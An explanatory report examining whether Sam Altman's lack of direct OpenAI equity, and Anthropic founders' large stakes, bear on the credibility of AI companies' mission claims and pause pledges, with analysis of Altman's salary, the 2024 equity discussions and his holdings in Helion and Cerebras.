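# AI Chief Executives Without Equity and the Credibility of Their Mission Claims

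## What does it mean for an AI company's chief executive to hold no equity?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, owns no shares in the company in his own name. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff founded and that makes the Claude models. He and Anthropic's six other founders each own shares worth tens of billions of dollars. Both companies say they put a public purpose above profit, and have said they would slow down or stop if safety required it.

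Equity is an ownership share in a company, or a right to receive one, and its worth rises and falls with the company's value. A chief executive without equity would seem to have no money to lose if the company slowed down, which can suggest that he does the job for some other reason. Altman no longer defends the arrangement. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, reports that he called it a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing" in an interview that Vanity Fair published on 5 October 2026. He explained that most people do not think about the world that way.

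### Forms of equity

A share is a slice of a company's ownership, so someone who holds one million of a company's 100 million shares owns 1% of it. Companies also pay staff with rights to future shares, commonly stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, called the exercise price, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share at a later date, usually on condition that the employee still works there, and it keeps some value as long as the share does. Vesting is the schedule on which employees earn these rights outright, often over about four years. Someone halfway through a four-year schedule has a strong interest in what the company will be worth in two years.

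Investors and business partners sometimes receive a similar right, called a warrant. OpenAI's *Our structure* defines a warrant as "a contractual right to receive equity in the future", and OpenAI's nonprofit parent holds one.

Founders normally end up with large stakes because they start with the whole company and divide the shares among themselves when the shares are worth almost nothing. Later investors mostly buy newly issued shares, which reduces each founder's percentage, but the founders' shares become worth many times more if the company does well. Investors tend to like founders to have large stakes because founders then gain when investors do. Altman co-founded OpenAI, and founders rarely run a company of its size without owning equity in it.

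"No equity" usually means no direct stake, whether held in a person's own name or through that person's trusts. A chief executive without a direct stake can still have an indirect stake or outside holdings. An indirect stake is exposure through a fund or another company that owns part of the business. Altman has a very small one through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Outside holdings are investments in other companies, including those that sell to or buy from the company the chief executive runs. For example, a chief executive who owns no shares in his own company but owns part of a power company that supplies its data centres can grow richer as the data centres multiply.

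### Money at risk

The basic sum for what a shareholder stands to lose from a pause is short:

money at risk = shares held × fall in the price per share

Suppose a company's share price drops from $50 to $40 when it announces a pause. A chief executive with 2 million shares loses $20 million. A colleague with options to buy 2 million shares at $45 each could have made $5 a share by exercising them just before the announcement, but would make nothing just after it. The colleague loses less on paper, $10 million, but that is the entire profit the options would have made that day. Someone who owns 5% of a fund with 2 million shares indirectly holds 100,000 shares and loses $1 million. A chief executive with no shares, options or fund stake loses nothing from the drop, however large it is.

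The formula measures the fall in share price from what the price would have been without the pause, so a shareholder also loses money if the pause only stops the price from rising. The loss on outside holdings is calculated separately, as the number of shares held in a supplier or customer multiplied by the fall in that company's share price. That loss depends on how much of the company's business comes from the AI company.

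The calculation is also easier for some companies than for others. A listed company's shares get a new price every trading day, while a private company's get one only when investors put in new money or the company arranges a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees and early holders can sell shares to investors.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic are built

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power, so they set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to an agreed limit, which was 100 times their money for the first round of investors, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. The rules at the time treated a director's equity as a conflict of interest. Only a minority of the board could hold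 financial stakes at once, and those who did had to recuse themselves from votes where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) cited the independent directors' lack of equity and said that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees.

The caps lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Every holder now has ordinary stock with no limit on its gains. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. When the change took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500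 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, therefore has a large financial stake in the company, regardless of what its chief executive owns. A 10% fall from the October 2025 valuation would cut the value of that stake by about $13 billion. Writing as chair of OpenAI's board, Taylor (2025) presented this link as a benefit in *Built to benefit everyone*, because the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit will have to spend on philanthropy. OpenAI remains private, and Altman has ruled out a stock market listing in 2026.

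Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its structure separates voting power from financial interest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it first sells stock to the American public, describes several classes of shares. One class belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. A single share of another class belongs to a company set up by the seven founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Neither class gives its holder any claim on Anthropic's profits or value, so neither is equity in the sense defined above. The founders' equity consists of separate shares that do have financial value.

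The public buys Class A shares, which each carry a financial stake and one vote. Anthropic priced them at $83 each on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. When the sale closed on 20 November, buyers had taken 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $93.5 billion. Existing holders sold fewer than 24 million of those, so nearly all the money went to the company. Because the shares now have a daily market price, anyone who knows how many shares a founder owns can calculate how much that founder loses when the price falls.

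### Mission claims and pause pledges

A mission claim is a statement that a company or its leader puts a public purpose ahead of profit. OpenAI used one as a heading in its 2019 announcement, "The mission comes first". In September 2026, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In the Vanity Fair interview on 11 September, he said that he believes the mission and strong returns are compatible, and that the mission takes priority if they are ever in tension.

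Anthropic's filing is more guarded. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's purpose of "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is weaker than a promise to put the purpose first. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that commercial goals and competitive pressure influence its safety decisions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) noted.

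Mission claims are hard to test. The people who make them rarely say what would show them to be false, and as long as the same actions serve both the mission and profit, a sincere leader and an insincere one will act alike.

A pause pledge is a more specific promise to slow or stop developing or releasing AI systems if stated safety conditions are not met, so outsiders can check whether the conditions were met and whether the company acted. OpenAI came close to making one in its 2019 announcement, when it said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a race that would crowd out safety, even if this meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors". A pledge can also depend on what rivals do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants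 the whole industry to move together.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's move to the stock market, distinguishes pausing work on the next model from withdrawing a model already on sale. Withdrawing a model cuts off its income at once, while pausing the next one leaves current sales alone but puts later sales in doubt. The essay also distinguishes a company's own decision to pause from a government order to suspend its models, though the two can look much the same from outside. Only the company's own decision is evidence of whether its leaders keep their word.

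### Why a pause could lower a company's value

Investors value AI companies mostly for profits they expect years from now. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the finance professor Aswath Damodaran had valued Anthropic at $1.475 trillion on assumptions about its revenue in 2036. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Doubts about such a company's long-term prospects can therefore sharply lower its price, even if this year's sales hold up.

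Rivals make the problem worse. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz still called the growth poor. He attributed it largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with those of OpenAI and others, though he also mentioned seasonal effects. If a few months of seemingly weaker models can slow growth, deliberately pausing while competitors continue would presumably slow it more. He also reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up AI development, one of the activities a pause would be most likely to interrupt.

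AI companies also commit to paying for computing power years in advance. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and EconoTimes at about $265.6 billion. The figures differ so much that they probably cover different sets of contracts. Both are far more than the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company had on hand before it listed. Future sales have to cover much of the rest, and a long pause would put those sales at risk while many of the payments still fell due.

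However, a pause that prevents a disaster also protects the company's value. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A shareholder who took these warnings seriously might welcome a delay.

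Equity gives a leader a reason to avoid accidents that would ruin the company, but a weaker reason than the public has, because a shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares. Suppose that a pause would cost a tenth of the company's value and completely remove the risk of an accident that would make the shares worthless. For a shareholder who looks only at the average outcome, the pause is worthwhile if that risk is above one in ten. Below that, the shareholder does better to carry on, even though the accident might do vastly more harm to other people than the company was ever worth.

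The stock price may already reflect some of the cost of a pause. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to weigh its public purpose could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Buyers who expect the company to give up some profit for safety will offer less at the outset, so an actual pause would lower the price less.

### Motive and conduct

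Altman's lack of a direct stake bears on two separate questions. One is whether having no equity shows what a leader wants. It could, if a person who cared mainly about money would not have turned down the shares. Economists call such an act a signal. But how much it shows depends on why the leader has no shares. A leader who turned down a fortune has revealed more than one who was already rich, who gave up shares when nobody knew they would be worth much, or who expected to receive some later.

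The other question is whether having no equity changes what a leader will do when a pause is due. Here, the reason for having no equity hardly matters. A chief executive who lacks shares through an accident of paperwork and one who refused them on principle both have no shares that a pause could devalue, so neither has that reason to keep going. Their conduct depends on what else they could lose by pausing, including the value of outside holdings, the job itself and the goodwill of the investors and employees who do own shares. It also depends on whether anything would stop them from breaking a promise to pause, which is a matter of commitment rather than motive.

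A chief executive's motives don't settle whether the company would pause development. A leader who sincerely gave up a fortune might still find that the board, the staff and the company's creditors all need the next model to ship. Another might care a good deal about money and pause anyway, because an outside body has the power to require it. The same distinction applies at Anthropic, where the founders have billions of dollars at stake. Their shares give them a financial reason to resist a costly pause, but are weak evidence of why they started the company, since founders with all kinds of motives hold shares.

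## What does Sam Altman own in OpenAI, and did he nearly get a stake?

In September 2024, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that a restructuring of OpenAI might give Altman a large holding, and the board's chair confirmed that directors had discussed paying him in equity. OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. Altman confirmed to Vanity Fair in September 2026 that he still held no shares directly.

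### The 2019 rule on directors' stakes

According to Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say*, Altman had said before September 2024 that he took no shares because the board needed a majority of disinterested directors, meaning directors with no stake in the company. He had also said that he had enough money and did the job because he loved it.

The explanation about disinterested directors can be tested against the rules OpenAI announced in March 2019, when it set up its for-profit arm. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in that arm at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts to those groups.

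The board then had eight members, three of whom worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Three out of eight is a minority, so all three could have owned shares as long as none of the five outside directors did. But the charitable foundation of one outside director, Reid Hoffman, had invested in OpenAI. If OpenAI counted that investment as Hoffman's own stake, only two of the employees could have held shares. There is a good case for not counting it, because a charity's gains do not belong to its founder.

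The limit also depends on the size of the board. The table below applies the 2019 rule to the board at four dates, taking a minority to mean fewer than half. It is unclear whether the rule was still in force at the later dates.

| Date | Directors | Most who could hold stakes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 8 | 3 |
| November 2023 | 6 | 2 |
| End of 2024 | 9 | 4 |
| 2026 | 11 | 5 |

Altman's explanation fits best in November 2023, when he, Brockman and Sutskever held three of the board's six seats, so at least one of them had to go without shares. Fortune (2023) described a stricter rule that month, under which no director could have a financial interest in OpenAI. If that was right, Altman could not have owned shares and kept his seat.

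By the end of 2024 the explanation was much weaker. According to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year, the nonprofit had nine voting directors, eight of them independent. The ninth was presumably Altman, since the form doesn't count a chief executive as independent even if he owns no shares. If the other eight had no stakes, giving Altman equity would still have left the board with a large disinterested majority. The same is true of the current board, where OpenAI lists ten independent directors alongside him.

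The 2019 rule gave OpenAI a reason to limit how many directors held shares, but it did not bar Altman in particular. He could have taken shares in 2019, or taken them later and left the board.

Forgoing equity cost Altman money, but it also preserved some of his power under the 2019 rule. A proposal to pause development could easily have counted as a conflict between investors' interests and the mission, and he could have voted on it because he had no stake. Altman has not given this as a reason for forgoing equity.

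### The Senate hearing and the Y Combinator stake

Altman made his best-known statement about his finances on 16 May 2023, while testifying to a Senate subcommittee about how the government should regulate AI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a rush transcript of the hearing. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what rules they would make. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, a set of safety standards, and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer them, and Altman answered that he loved his current job.

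Kennedy then asked Altman if he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman replied that he was doing the job because he loved it.

Altman's answer probably helped him as a witness. He was asking Congress to regulate his own industry, and senators had reason to wonder whether he wanted rules that would hold back OpenAI's smaller rivals. If he had no shares, he would seem to have little to gain from such rules.

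He did, however, have a small indirect stake through Y Combinator, where he was president from 2014 to 2019. About five weeks after the hearing, Altman repeated at a Bloomberg technology conference that he had no stake in OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that he stood to gain only an "immaterial" amount through Y Combinator.

Altman's "no equity" answer was accurate about direct stakes. His defenders can add that he spoke publicly about the Y Combinator interest within weeks. Critics can answer that Kennedy was asking whether he made money from OpenAI, and that the witnesses had sworn to tell the whole truth. A senator who learned of the indirect stake only later could reasonably feel that the answer was incomplete. Altman's wording in 2026 was more careful, and would have left little to argue about if he had used it with Kennedy. He told Vanity Fair that he had no direct equity and a "tiny,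 tiny sliver of exposure" through Y Combinator, as Dina reported.

The words "immaterial" and "tiny" don't give the size of a stake, and even a tiny share of OpenAI can be worth a lot of money. Reuters put the company's value at $14 billion in 2021 and $150 billion in the funding round OpenAI was negotiating in September 2024. By October 2025 the figure was about $500 billion. A hypothetical 0.01% stake, if new share issues had not diluted it, would have been worth $1.4 million in 2021, $15 million in 2024 and $50 million in 2025. Most people would find $50 million a strong incentive, but it would be at most a twentieth of Altman's wealth, because he was already a billionaire from his investments in start-ups.

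The stake matters more for Y Combinator itself. The technology writer John Gruber raised it in May 2026 while discussing a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The investigation quoted Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, several times on whether Altman can be trusted (Gruber, 2026). Readers weighing Graham's comments may want to know that Y Combinator has a financial interest in OpenAI doing well.

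### The 2024 plan to give Altman equity

In late September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was planning to turn its main business into a for-profit benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake, OpenAI would remove the caps on investors' returns, and Altman would receive equity for the first time. Unnamed people familiar with the plan told Reuters that lawyers and shareholders were still working out the details and that the timetable was uncertain. Reuters could not establish how much equity Altman would get.

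Bloomberg had a number. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*, recounts, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had considered giving Altman 7% of the company, which could add $10 billion to his wealth. The sum is easy to check:

7% × $150 billion = $10.5 billion

A stake of that size would not have been unusual. A venture capitalist named Madasamy told Fortune (2024) that a founder like Altman would typically still have 7% or more of a company at OpenAI's stage. The timing would have been unusual, because founders normally receive their shares at the start, and Altman would have received his after OpenAI had become one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

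Altman responded at a staff meeting on 26 September. He told employees there were no plans to give him a "giant equity stake", according to an unnamed employee cited by CNBC. On whether he would get equity at all, he reportedly said, "There are no current plans here."

Bret Taylor, the board's chair, gave the only on-the-record statement. He said the board had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would benefit the company and its mission, but that "no specific figures have been discussed nor have any decisions been made."

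These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested, since all of them are consistent with a board that was considering equity for its chief executive but had not decided. Altman denied "current" plans for a "giant" stake, which did not rule out a smaller stake or a later one. The clearest disagreement is over the 7%. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had considered that figure, while Taylor said the board had discussed no specific figures. Both could be true if executives, lawyers or investors had worked with the number before it reached the directors.

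The evidence supports the claims that OpenAI's board seriously considered giving Altman equity and that outsiders had some reason to expect a large amount. Saying that he nearly received 7% of the company would be an exaggeration.

The idea came up partly because of investors. Altman and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the staff meeting that investors were concerned about his lack of a stake, and a person familiar with the situation told Fortune that they were "pushing hard" for him to have one. Investors had recently had reason to worry that he might not stay at the company. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had dismissed him, then taken him back five days later, and an investor told Fortune at the time that nobody had kept investors informed. A large stake would have given Altman a financial reason to stay.

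The same source told Fortune that Altman was resisting. By this account, he said that people who did not understand the "intrinsic motivation of getting to helpful AGI faster" should not be investing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The remark is second-hand, but it suggests that Altman is driven by a wish to reach AGI sooner rather than by money, and someone with that wish could be as reluctant to pause as any shareholder.

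### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI did not carry out the plan Reuters had described. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the nonprofit kept control in the restructuring OpenAI completed that October.

OpenAI's published breakdown of who owned the company afterwards does not list Altman separately. Any shares he had could be included in the 47% held by employees, former employees and other investors, so the breakdown does not prove that he received none. The better evidence is his own confirmation in September 2026 that he had no direct equity. He said this in an interview rather than a legal filing, but a false answer would be risky for the head of a company that expects to eventually go public.

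OpenAI could still give him shares. The restructured company pays people in ordinary stock, and OpenAI has cited attracting and keeping talent as one of the benefits of the change. A stock market listing would be a natural time for the board to reconsider. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, but he spoke to Vanity Fair about what OpenAI would do "when we go public". A company that lists in the United States must disclose its chief executive's shareholding and pay, including any stock awards, so the public would learn of a grant by then.

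The prospect of an equity grant could influence Altman before he receives anything, depending on the grant's form. If he expected a fixed number of shares, he would already gain from anything that raised their price. If he expected shares worth a fixed number of dollars, the price before the grant would not matter to him, because a lower price would mean more shares. If he expected stock options, he might prefer a low price until the day of the grant, since options normally let the holder buy at that day's price. There is no public evidence that Altman expects any of these. But having no equity today protects less against a financial motive than a binding promise never to accept any would.

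### Altman's salary

Tax filings show that Altman's pay is low for the head of a company of any size. American nonprofits must report what they and their related organisations pay their directors and senior staff, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects OpenAI's reports.

| Year | Salary | Other pay and benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2019 | $24,143 | $3,957 | $28,100 |
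| 2020 | $55,108 | $8,472 | $63,580 |
| 2021 | $58,333 | $8,459 | $66,792 |
| 2022 | $62,400 | $11,146 | $73,546 |
| 2023 | $64,957 | $11,044 | $76,001 |
| 2024 | $65,638 | $48,036 | $113,674 |

Organisations related to the nonprofit paid all of this money. The total rose by about half in 2024, almost entirely because of benefits and other pay, while his salary rose by less than $700. Three of the outside directors, including Taylor, the board's part-time chair, each received $140,000 that year, which was more than Altman received.

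The figures broadly support what Altman told Kennedy. His 2023 salary was more than the cost of health insurance but far less than the head of a large technology company could earn. Carson and Metz (2024) called the sum modest in *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows*.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a newer return, for 2025, but the quoted passages cover the Foundation's wealth and give no figure for Altman's pay. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity, plus rights to another $26.8 billion. If the $140.2 billion still represented 26% of the company, OpenAI was worth about $540 billion, and a 7% stake would have been worth about $38 billion. New share issues since 2024 would have reduced Altman's percentage somewhat, but $38 billion still shows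 the rough size of what he went without.

If Altman lost his job because of a pause, he would give up a salary of around $114,000 a year, which is trivial for a billionaire.

### Why Altman came to regret it

At the Bloomberg conference in 2023, Altman said he had wondered about taking a single share so that he would never again have to explain why he had no equity. One share would not have changed his incentives, but it would have let him give the answer people expect from a founder.

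He went further in the Vanity Fair interview, which the magazine's global editorial director, Mark Guiducci, recorded in San Francisco. (Vanity Fair's parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI, which the magazine disclosed on air.) Altman said that money used to motivate him strongly and that he still likes nice things, but that there is no more "stuff" he wants. He said this is why he wishes he had just taken the stock. Someone who wants nothing more has little use for shares, so he may have meant that owning them would not have changed how he behaved, and that refusing them gained him nothing and made people trust him less.

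Refusing money could have that effect because people judge what others say partly by what they stand to gain. When a founder with a large stake says a product is safe, listeners know he profits from selling it and can discount the claim. When a founder has no stake, they have to find another explanation for why he works so hard. He might be devoted to the mission, but he might also want power, be making money somewhere less visible, or expect to get his shares later.

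A founder who refuses shares can raise both trust and suspicion. In a made-up example, an observer starts out thinking there is a 70% chance that a founder mainly wants money from the company, a 15% chance that he is devoted to its mission, and a 15% chance that he has some hidden aim. The founder then turns down his shares. If founders who want money from the company never do this, and the other two kinds are equally likely to, the chances of devotion and of a hidden aim each rise to 50%. An observer who considers ordinary greed fairly harmless and a hidden aim dangerous could end up trusting the founder less than before.

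Three facts make Altman's refusal of OpenAI shares look less like a plain sacrifice, though they don't prove that he turned them down to mislead anyone. He has investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. OpenAI's board discussed giving him equity after he had spent years explaining why he had none. And when Guiducci asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that this "would be closer to true".

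Altman's account of the damage is his own opinion, and he is not neutral. A chief executive who might one day accept a grant has an interest in saying that having no shares was a mistake, because that makes a later grant look like a correction. He may also be blaming the missing equity for distrust that has other causes, such as the board's dismissal of him in 2023 over a breakdown in communication and trust.

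Taking the stock would have made Altman's motives easier to understand, but it would also have given him a strong financial reason not to pause, a drawback he did not mention. With 7% of OpenAI at its value at the end of 2025, he would have lost about $3.8 billion if the company's value had fallen by a tenth.

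## Which of Altman's other investments depend on OpenAI's growth?

Most of Altman's fortune is in companies other than OpenAI, and several of them do business with it. The fullest public list of those companies comes from a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival AI company. Musk accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves, and asked for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. Altman rejected the claims.

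On 12 May 2026, while Altman was testifying in Oakland, California, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a document listing Altman's investments in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt with OpenAI* (2026) put the combined value of these investments at more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. According to *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich*, a 2024 Wall Street Journal report, Altman estimated that he and his funds had backed more than 400 companies in all.

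### How exposed each company is

A pause at OpenAI would hurt some of the nine companies much more than others. The ratings in the table's last column are judgements based on what each company sells and how much it relies on OpenAI or on AI data centres in general.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake, end of 2025 | Likely harm from a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion | Large if the pause is long |
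| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | Large |
| Humane | AI devices | Not reported | Moderate |
| Software Applications | AI software | Not reported | Moderate |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing medicine | $258 million | Small |
| Formation Bio (formerly Trialspark) | Drug development using AI | Not reported | Small |
| Stripe | Payments | $633 million | Very small |
| Lattice (legally Degree) | Staff management software | Not reported | Very small |
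| Reddit | Online discussion | Sold by then | None |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Retro's value depends mainly on whether its treatments work, but if investors also pay extra for its partnership with OpenAI, a pause would hurt it more than its rating indicates. Stripe handles payments for so many kinds of businesses that it would lose very little if one customer stopped growing.

Helion is the only company on the list that depends heavily on OpenAI's growth and is also a very large holding for Altman. His stake in it makes up about two thirds of the value Reuters reported.

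### Helion

Helion is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power, and Helion has no revenue. Altman became chairman of its board in 2015 and personally invested $375 million in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. GeekWire reported from the trial that he confirmed owning roughly a third of the company.

Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The companies signed an agreement in 2024 that gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power later. They signed another in March 2026, when Altman left Helion's board. OpenAI has never bought or received electricity from Helion.

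Altman also wanted OpenAI to invest. Jin and Clark (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Side Hustles Blur the Line*, reported that he asked it to lead a funding round after Helion had fallen behind on its promises and begun to run short of cash. The House Oversight Committee (2026), which quoted the Journal's reporting in a letter to Altman, gave the terms as an investment of roughly $500 million at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Helion's previous valuation, from January 2025, was $5.4 billion. The effect on Altman's stake is easy to work out:

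$1.7 billion ÷ $5.4 billion ≈ 31%

31% × $35 billion ≈ $11 billion

OpenAI would have bought about 1.4% of Helion, and the paper value of Altman's stake would have risen by more than $9 billion, or over $18 for each dollar OpenAI invested. The new shares would have reduced his percentage slightly, with little effect on that gain. His Helion stake would have been worth $11 billion, about as much as the 7% of OpenAI that Bloomberg reported in 2024 he might receive.

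The gain was only on paper, and Altman could hardly have sold a third of a company with no revenue at that price. But he borrows against his start-up shares through a JPMorgan credit line, so a higher valuation could help him even if he never sold.

OpenAI declined to invest in Helion. But it obtained rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, according to the newsletter summary in Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment* (2026). That is roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, and Helion has yet to finish its first power plant. The newsletter also reports that Helion has used the agreement to attract other investors.

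In June, Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and it named neither OpenAI nor Altman among the investors. That valuation was less than half the $35 billion in the proposal to OpenAI, which suggests that the proposed price was well above what other buyers would pay. Even the lower valuation may not be fully independent, because Thrive Capital, which led the round, is also an investor in OpenAI. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese-language article that draws on the Journal's reporting, put Altman's stake after the round at $4.1 billion or more. Scaling the trial figure to the new valuation gives about $4.7 billion.

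It is hard to say how much of that rise came from OpenAI. Helion had also reported record temperatures in its test machine, and Mathur's *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* linked the deal to surging demand for electricity from AI data centres. Helion has no current income to lose from a short pause at OpenAI. A long pause would cast doubt on whether OpenAI would ever use its 50 gigawatts, and Helion's valuation depends on investors expecting such sales.

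Engineering problems could matter more to Helion than anything OpenAI does. Helion has promised to supply Microsoft from 2028, but in September, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty over fusion startup’s Microsoft timeline* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that this date was in doubt. Investors had still increased the funding round to $500 million.

### Cerebras

Cerebras makes chips for inference, which means running finished AI models for users. In 2025 it got 86% of its revenue from two organisations in Abu Dhabi, according to Doolpa's *Cerebras Files for Nasdaq IPO Under Ticker CBRS* (2026). In January 2026 it announced a contract to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028. The contract was worth over $10 billion at first, and later reports put it at over $20 billion. OpenAI, rather than Altman, also received warrants for up to 10% of Cerebras.

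*OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026) reported that OpenAI accounted for 34% of Cerebras's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. On 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was running nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter revenue target. Cerebras shares fell almost 18% the next day. Shares in Oracle, which also has OpenAI as one of its largest customers, fell more than 9%.

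Cerebras shares fell on the suggestion that OpenAI might have less to spend, even though OpenAI had not cancelled any orders. This is the closest thing to a test of how a pause on training new models would affect OpenAI's suppliers. The comparison isn't exact, because the shares had climbed sharply earlier that week and some of the fall may have been investors taking profits. OpenAI would also need chips to run its existing models during a pause, though investors would probably still worry about orders after 2028.

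Altman's stake in Cerebras is small relative to his wealth. Wallstreetcn reported that it had grown more than sixfold between December 2025 and June 2026, which would make it worth about $20 million. An 18% fall would cost him $3.6 million, less than a thousandth of the $4 billion that Forbes estimated he was worth in May. Molo questioned Altman about the contract at the trial, but it gave him only a very weak financial motive.

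### What a pause would cost Altman

In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to keep OpenAI's "model pause" in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

Suppose that a long pause lowered Helion's value by 10%, Cerebras's by 18%, and Stripe's and Retro's by 1% each. The percentages for Helion, Stripe and Retro are invented for the sake of the example. With Helion at $4.1 billion, Altman would lose:

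| Holding | Assumed value | Assumed fall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | $4.1 billion | 10% | $410 million |
| Cerebras | $20 million | 18% | $4 million |
| Stripe and Retro | $891 million | 1% | $9 million |
| Total | | | about $420 million |

That is a lot of money, even for a billionaire, and almost all of it comes from Helion. But it is only about a ninth of the $3.8 billion that Altman would have lost on a 7% stake in OpenAI if its value had fallen by a tenth. Helion would have to lose more than nine tenths of its value to cost him as much. His outside holdings therefore give him a real financial reason to dislike a pause, but a much weaker one than a typical founder's stake would.

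Debt could strengthen that reason. A lender that holds shares as security can usually ask for more security, or for its money back, when the shares lose value. How much this matters depends on how much Altman has borrowed, which is not public.

Because of his holdings, some kinds of pause would also hurt Altman more financially than others. If OpenAI paused alone, rivals would go on building data centres, and Helion could hope to sell them the power that OpenAI no longer wanted. If the whole industry paused, demand for power would fall across the industry. An OpenAI shareholder might well prefer the industry-wide pause, because competitors could not use the time to overtake, but it would be worse for an investor in Helion. Altman is both, though his tiny indirect stake in OpenAI probably counts for less than his third of Helion.

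### Reddit and the meaning of recusal

Altman testified that he consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Molo asked what the recusal covered, Altman said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." He said he was recused "on both sides" of the 2024 agreement and did not sign it.

This recusal is narrow. Altman could still suggest the partnership to the board and vouch for it, as he did in 2022, and could later ask OpenAI to invest. Employees would also have known what their chief executive wanted. According to the reporting quoted by the House committee, some were "unnerved" by the proposed investment and avoided a Slack channel about it because they worried that their messages might end up in court. OpenAI eventually refused to invest, so the safeguards, or at least the objections, had some effect.

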